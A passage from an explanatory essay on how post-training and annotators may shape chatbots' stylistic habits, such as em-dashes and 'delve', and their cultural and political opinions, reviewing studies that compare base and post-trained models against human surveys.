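| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The human essays averaged 3.23. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 behaved as the theory predicts, but Claude and Gemini dropped their dashes along with the headings. Freeburg attributes these differences to post-training and acknowledges that this makes the theory hard to refute, since both high and low rates fit it.

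The evidence that base models already tend to use em-dashes is also thin. It consists of four em-dashes in 8,186 words from the base version of Llama 3.1, or 0.49 per 1,000, well below the average for the human essays. The post-trained version produced none.

The table does show that em-dash use depends heavily on the developer. The rate in OpenAI's models fell by almost 90% between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. When Freeburg explicitly forbade em-dashes in a test, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words, while GPT-5.4 used none. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports Altman's announcement that ChatGPT would finally obey users who told it to avoid em-dashes.

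### Why chatbots with different annotators share habits

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, probably did not use the same annotators as OpenAI, yet DeepSeek V3 uses em-dashes freely. Juzek and colleagues found that models from four countries overuse much the same formal vocabulary. The developers may have trained on similar text, or their annotators may share tastes that have little to do with region. A model can also learn habits from another company's chatbot.

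In the simplest case, a chatbot picks up a habit because its developer deliberately trains it on a rival's answers. The developer might have the rival's chatbot answer 100,000 prompts, then train its own model to imitate the answers. If 5% of them contain "delve", the new model learns to use the word about that often on similar prompts, and its own post-training may push the rate higher. This can happen even if none of the second company's annotators liked the word. Using a rival's model instead of people to judge answers could also pass on that model's preferences.

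Even if a developer never does this, its model can still pick up chatbot habits from the web. Brewster (2026) analysed 1,276 leading essays on the newsletter platform Substack and found that em-dashes had risen from about one per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to nearly five in 2026. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that em-dashes had also become more common in congressional press releases, and *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found the same in medical preprints. Some of these writers may have picked up the habit from reading chatbot text rather than from using chatbots to write, but a model trained on their work would learn it either way.

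The habits that the next models learn depend on when developers collect the training text. In the conference papers that Kosch and colleagues studied, "delve" rose about ninefold between 2022 and 2024, then fell back to its old level by 2026. Dashes of all kinds rose by about 70% in 2026, although that is only one year's papers. Training a model on the 2026 papers instead of the 2024 ones would therefore expose it to less "delve" and more dashes.

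Goedecke doubts that Chinese models got their em-dashes from American ones, because Chinese companies can train strong models by themselves. But those companies could still have used American chatbots' output. If they did, a Chinese model's "delve" could go back to Nigerian annotators who worked on an American model. When chatbots share a habit, it is unsafe to attribute it to any one chatbot's own annotators, though some company's annotators may still have started it.

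Small details can help distinguish copying from common taste. In a quick test for *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from*, Keleher found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 put spaces around all 62 of its em-dashes, while GPT-4.1 left them out of 52 of its 58. If either company had trained its model to imitate the other's answers, the model should have copied the spacing along with the dashes, unless the company changed the spacing.

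Broad measures of similarity are harder to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that it compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts. Two people asked for a metaphor about time will also give more similar answers than two people asked about different things. Much of the measured similarity came from the shared prompt, though some remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this.

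Goblins would be a better test of copying, because OpenAI has published where they came from and roughly when they began. If a rival's model started comparing software bugs to goblins and gremlins after ChatGPT did, and the rival had never rewarded a nerdy personality in training, copying would be the likely explanation. The absence of goblins would be much weaker evidence against copying, since the rival could have read OpenAI's account and filtered them out.

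## Whose values chatbots express after training

Annotators could pass on opinions as well as words. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the two largest groups in OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's annotators. If these annotators passed on their norms, InstructGPT's answers about religion, family or politics should be closer to opinions common in the Philippines and Bangladesh than the answers of its base model, GPT-3, are.

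The best-known studies of chatbots' values did not make this comparison. They found that chatbots mostly answer like people in Western countries, and one study that followed models through post-training found that the training moved them towards American opinion and away from Nigerian opinion. This is evidence against a strong influence from annotators in poorer countries, but a weak influence is still possible because the models might have moved even further without those annotators.

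### Giving a chatbot an opinion poll

Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question that pollsters have already asked thousands of people. They can read the probability the model assigns to each option's letter (A, B, C or D) without having it write an answer, then scale the probabilities to add up to 100%. They compare the result with the share of people in each country who chose each option.

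Suppose a survey asks whether adult children should support their parents with money. These figures are invented:

| | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filipinos | 50% | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Americans | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Base model | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Assistant | 10% | 60% | 25% | 5% |

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measure how far the answers in one row would have to move to match another. Turning the assistant's row into the Americans' means moving 20% of the answers one step from "agree" to "disagree" and 10% one step from "disagree" to "disagree strongly", for a total of 0.30. The largest possible total is 3, when every answer moves three steps, so the distance is 0.30 ÷ 3 = 0.10 and the match is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

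| | Match with Filipinos | Match with Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Assistant | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Post-training moved this model towards American opinion and away from Filipino opinion, the opposite of the prediction. Testing only the assistant would show the American lean, but not whether post-training caused it.

A close match can also be weak evidence of shared values. A model that gave each option 25% whatever the question would score 0.92 with the Americans, higher than the assistant, because these Americans are divided. It would score only 0.71 with the Filipinos. Averaging over hundreds of questions does not remove this problem if one country's people are usually more divided than another's.

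### Closer to some Americans than others

Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from American polls to nine models made by OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The base models were closest to people with low incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. These are some of the scores for an OpenAI base model, davinci, and a later model trained with human feedback, text-davinci-003:

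| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Every score fell, and the liberals' fell least, though people often describe this result as a move towards liberals. One reason for the fall is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, so it matched any divided group badly. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which a sample of liberals would not.

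Training on feedback did not always have this effect. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed much like the base models, so the shift in OpenAI's models probably came from the company's particular data or methods.

Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups whose opinions are closest to those of OpenAI's models resemble InstructGPT's annotators, who were mostly young and had degrees. They warn that this resemblance does not show who labelled the data. Their polls covered only the United States, so the study could not have detected a shift towards opinion in Manila or Dhaka.

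The resemblance exposes a weakness in the prediction. A young graduate in Dhaka who ranks English answers for an American company may disagree with most Bangladeshis on many issues. Even if such annotators passed on their views perfectly, the chatbot might move away from Bangladesh's national average. A fairer test would compare the chatbot with young graduates in each country.

### Finished chatbots and world opinion

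Two other early studies compared chatbots with people in many countries, but they tested finished models. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They compared its answers with people's using the Jensen-Shannon distance, as Chooi did for pairs of words. This measure ignores the order of the options, so "agree" is no closer to "agree strongly" than to "disagree strongly".

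The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they still often differed from Americans' answers. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41.2% of Americans chose the economy, while the model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%.

This Western lean could come from the annotators, since most of the model's feedback came from North Americans, but it could also come from the training text, which was mostly in English. Durmus and colleagues report in a footnote that they also varied the amount of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. If North American annotators had caused the lean, more of their feedback should have strengthened it. The footnote gives no figures, so it is hard to know how large an effect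 they could have missed.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five OpenAI models on a map that political scientists use to compare 107 countries and territories. The map is based on answers to ten survey questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from concern with survival to self-expression, which includes tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and furthest from Jordan (4.10).

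GPT-3.5-turbo was much more secular than GPT-3, and Tao and colleagues suggest that bias in human feedback may have contributed. Using this as evidence about annotators has two problems. The GPT-3 version they tested was text-davinci-002, which Santurkar and colleagues classify as trained on human feedback, so this was not a comparison of a base model with an assistant. And if the tastes of Filipino and Bangladeshi annotators had shaped the model, it should probably have become more traditional, since both countries are very religious.

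### The same models before and after post-training

The most useful early evidence about post-training itself comes from Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They tested nine open models, including four chat models and the base models behind them, Llama 2 and Mistral. To measure opinions, they used the 245 questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection that pollsters had asked in each of seven countries: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia.

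They measured how much better each model matched Americans than people elsewhere. For Llama 2, the American lead in percentage points was:

| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model matched Nigerians slightly better than Americans, while the chat model matched Americans better than Nigerians. The other chat models changed in similar ways. The models did not change significantly relative to Western countries such as Germany and Australia.

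This is awkward for the theory that Nigerians left their mark on Llama 2. Chooi found that post-training moved its style slightly towards Nigerian writing, relative to American writing, but its opinions moved in the other direction. Both could be true, since an annotator might pass on a dislike of contractions without passing on any political views. (Chooi also tested a larger version of the model.)

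Still, the base model's apparent agreement with Nigerians may be weak evidence of similar values. Base models are poor at following instructions, and one that answers partly at random will more closely match whichever population has the more evenly spread answers. Some of the shift towards Americans could come from the chat model understanding the questions better.

Only Llama 2's chat model learned from human preference labels. The other three learned from GPT-4's preference labels, and they also moved towards American opinion. So a chatbot can shift this way without any human ranking its answers. But GPT-4 had learned from human feedback, so annotators could still have caused the shift indirectly.

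### Understanding Indian and Nigerian English

Ryan and colleagues also tested how well the models understood different varieties of English. They used transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian players in a game where one player describes a secret word without saying certain related words, and the other guesses it. Each model read the conversation up to the winning guess and had to supply the word.

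The base models did badly on all three varieties, guessing about 5% of the words (Llama) or 8% (Mistral). Training on example answers then helped the models built on Mistral a great deal, but not equally. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Model | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.3 |

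The largest gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to 17.1. Later training on preferences changed much less.

Post-training helped everyone, but it helped Americans most. This doesn't show that post-training destroyed an earlier equality, because the model had been getting 92% of the words wrong, which left little room for a gap between groups. The experiment also tested comprehension, and a chatbot could pick up "kindly" from Nigerian annotators and still follow Nigerian conversations less well than American ones.

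### Example answers and preference labels

The tests of English suggest that example answers matter more than preference labels, and Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found much the same for opinions. They post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and tested them repeatedly during training. In each test, the model answered 550 questions about contentious issues, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the issue, opposed it or stayed neutral.

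The example answers changed the models quickly, and different sets changed them in different ways. WildChat is a set of real conversations with an older OpenAI chatbot, and about 72% of the sampled examples on these subjects were neutral. Alpaca is a machine-written set that leans towards agreement. Neither was meant to teach opinions about immigration, but training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on the subject by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

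Preference labels usually had less effect, because the two answers in a pair tended to support the same position. If both answers support immigration and one is better organised, the annotator's choice is not evidence of their politics. Training on one of the two preference datasets, Anthropic's early collection from largely American annotators, barely changed the models' positions.

Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of ordinary preference data as minimal, which seems a little overstated. With the other dataset, UltraFeedback, support on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO (the kind of reinforcement learning OpenAI used for InstructGPT) and 27 under another method, but only 1 under DPO.

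The researchers then made pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always marked as preferred, DPO raised the small Llama 3 model's support on immigration by 53 points. PPO hardly changed it, probably because of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. So annotators can change a chatbot's opinions by choosing between answers, but only if the answers disagree and the training method lets the model change enough.

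InstructGPT's annotators also wrote example answers, and their opinions seem more likely to have reached the model that way. But some tasks, such as writing a story about a wise frog, reveal few opinions. To know how much the annotators could have passed on, one would need to count how many of the roughly 13,000 prompts they answered touched on religion, family or politics.

Reward models' scores are supposed to represent people's choices, but the base model's pretraining also influences them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma, a family of open models from Google. The two groups' values differed systematically, even when the researchers controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

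A bias in a reward model may also not carry over to the chatbot trained with it. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model behind the chatbot Starling to score answers naming different countries, for questions such as which has the best flag. Its ranking correlated strongly (0.93) with how favourably Americans viewed the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. Yet Starling's own ranking stayed close to that of its base model. Such questions were probably rare in training, so the reward model had little chance to influence Starling's answers.

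### Training on different people's labels

To isolate the annotators' effect, researchers have to train copies of one model on different people's labels. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), using ratings by 1,095 people in the United States and Germany of answers to questions about gender. They trained seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants, keeping the number of ratings equal within each pair.

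The differences between groups of raters carried over into the models trained on their ratings. Models trained on women's ratings wrote answers that were 3.4 percentage points less toxic than the answers of models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. This is good evidence that who does the rating can affect a model, even when everything else stays the same.

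The conditions were unusually favourable, though. An uncensored model had written the answers, and for some of them it was told to respond as a believer in patriarchy or as someone who promotes equality. Raters were therefore choosing between answers that differed in their values. Bhatia and colleagues found that such differences are rare in ordinary preference data.

Black participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, yet the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored 4.7 points lower for it. The results therefore also do not show that models simply absorb a group's outlook. Perhaps the high ratings gave those models less to learn from. GPT-4o-mini did the final scoring, so high scores may also reflect how closely a model's answers matched GPT-4o-mini's criteria for emotional awareness. On a sample of 50 answers, its scores agreed with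 human experts' 85% of the time.

Ali and colleagues collected ratings from 563 participants in the United States and 525 in Germany, but did not train a separate model on each country's ratings. Doing so would be useful, though Germans and Americans differ less on many questions than Americans and Bangladeshis do.

Deliberately training a model on one country's values does not always work as intended. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes models that researchers had fine-tuned for particular countries, including Mexico. On a question about happiness, the improvements were not concentrated in the target countries. Annotators' accidental influence could likewise shift a model's answers towards countries other than their own, and a study that looked only for a shift towards the annotators' country would miss it.

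### How far the answers can be trusted

Newer models also lean Western, but their exact positions on the map are unreliable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated Tao and colleagues' test with 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several from Chinese developers. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were on the self-expression side.

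Researchers asked each question under 30 slightly different instructions, which were neutral, friendly or combative in tone. Changing the tone alone moved one model by 2.4 map units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in the earlier study. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer under 25 of the other 29 instructions than it gave under the first. Llama 3.1 refused to answer that question or one about abortion, so the researchers could not place it on the map.

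For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad compared this variation, plus the variation between repeated runs, with the differences between models. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 cases, which seriously weakens any claim that one chatbot is more Swedish than another. It matters less for the finding that the models share a Western lean, because models that all give similar answers will differ by less than the noise even if those answers are plainly Western.

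However, "Western" describes the group only loosely. Qwen2.5-3B, a Chinese model, was on the self-expression side but far more secular than GPT-4o. The two were about 4.2 units apart, roughly as far as GPT-4o was from Jordan.

Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, add that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues may not agree with it on others. Santurkar and colleagues had similarly found that OpenAI's models, though generally liberal, gave conservative answers about religion. Annotators from religious countries could explain those answers, but the polls cannot rule out other explanations.

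Studies disagree about whether the language of a question affects whose opinions a model expresses. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the answers did not most closely match those of people who speak these languages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) concludes that language can significantly steer a model towards a country's opinions. English questions are a reasonable way to look for the influence of InstructGPT's annotators, because nearly all their work was in English.

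Naming a country in the prompt often brings a chatbot's answers closer to that country's views than changing the language does, but it can produce a caricature. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it assigned a 73.9% probability to "morally unacceptable", while about 31% of Russians chose that answer. GPT-4o's answers moved much closer to Jordan's values when Tao and colleagues told it to answer as a Jordanian, but much further from Finland's when told to answer as a Finn.

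*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) puts 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, prompting them to answer as people from countries that include Kenya and India. This can measure how well a chatbot imitates a Kenyan on request, but not whether Kenyans influenced its usual answers. Researchers would need to compare the chatbots with their base models to test that, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release theirs.

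### What else could cause a Western lean

Ali and colleagues' experiment shows that preference labels can encode annotators' cultural backgrounds, and it has become common to blame annotators for chatbots' cultural leanings. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, states in its background section that preference labels "inevitably encode the cultural backgrounds of the annotators involved". But if InstructGPT's labels had mainly encoded the national opinions of Filipinos and Bangladeshis, the model's Western lean would be surprising, so something else must have influenced it at least as strongly.

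English web text is an obvious possible source of the lean, since Americans and Europeans wrote much of it. Ryan and colleagues' results rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that the base model already has the full lean and post-training doesn't change it. Web text could still be the source, because a base model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, and post-training may favour the educated professionals whose tone suits an assistant, along with their opinions. The Qwen models learned from a great deal of Chinese text and were still on the self-expression side. This suggests that English text is not the whole explanation, though Nguyen and Ahmad questioned the models only in English.

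Developers' written guidelines could also produce the lean, just as clients' instructions often determine Indian annotators' labels. The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested had been trained partly on written principles, some of which encouraged non-American perspectives, but it still leaned towards Western countries. The principles may have reduced the lean, but testing that would require a copy of the model trained without them.

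Screening is a third possible explanation. OpenAI chose annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers about sensitive text, so the Filipinos who passed may have had more Californian views than those who failed. OpenAI could test this by comparing the screened annotators' choices on questions about values with those of the group it hired without screening. If the unscreened group's choices were at least as Western, screening would probably not be the cause.

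Annotators may also guess what American users want. Someone in Manila who disapproves of divorce might still choose a neutral answer about it because the user is probably American. The label would look the same if the annotator had no objection to divorce or was following a guideline. Surveys of finished chatbots and comparisons with base models therefore cannot separate the effects of guidelines, screening and guesswork.

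An experiment could separate the effect of annotators' own opinions from that of their guesses about American users. Researchers could ask people in Manila and Dhaka to judge each pair of answers twice, once by their own preference and once by what they think an American user would prefer, and train a copy of the same model on each set of judgements. If only the copy trained on the guesses moved towards American opinion, guessing would be a plausible cause of the lean in that direction. If both copies did, either the annotators' own views would be more Western than their countries' averages, or the lean would come from something their choices do not control.
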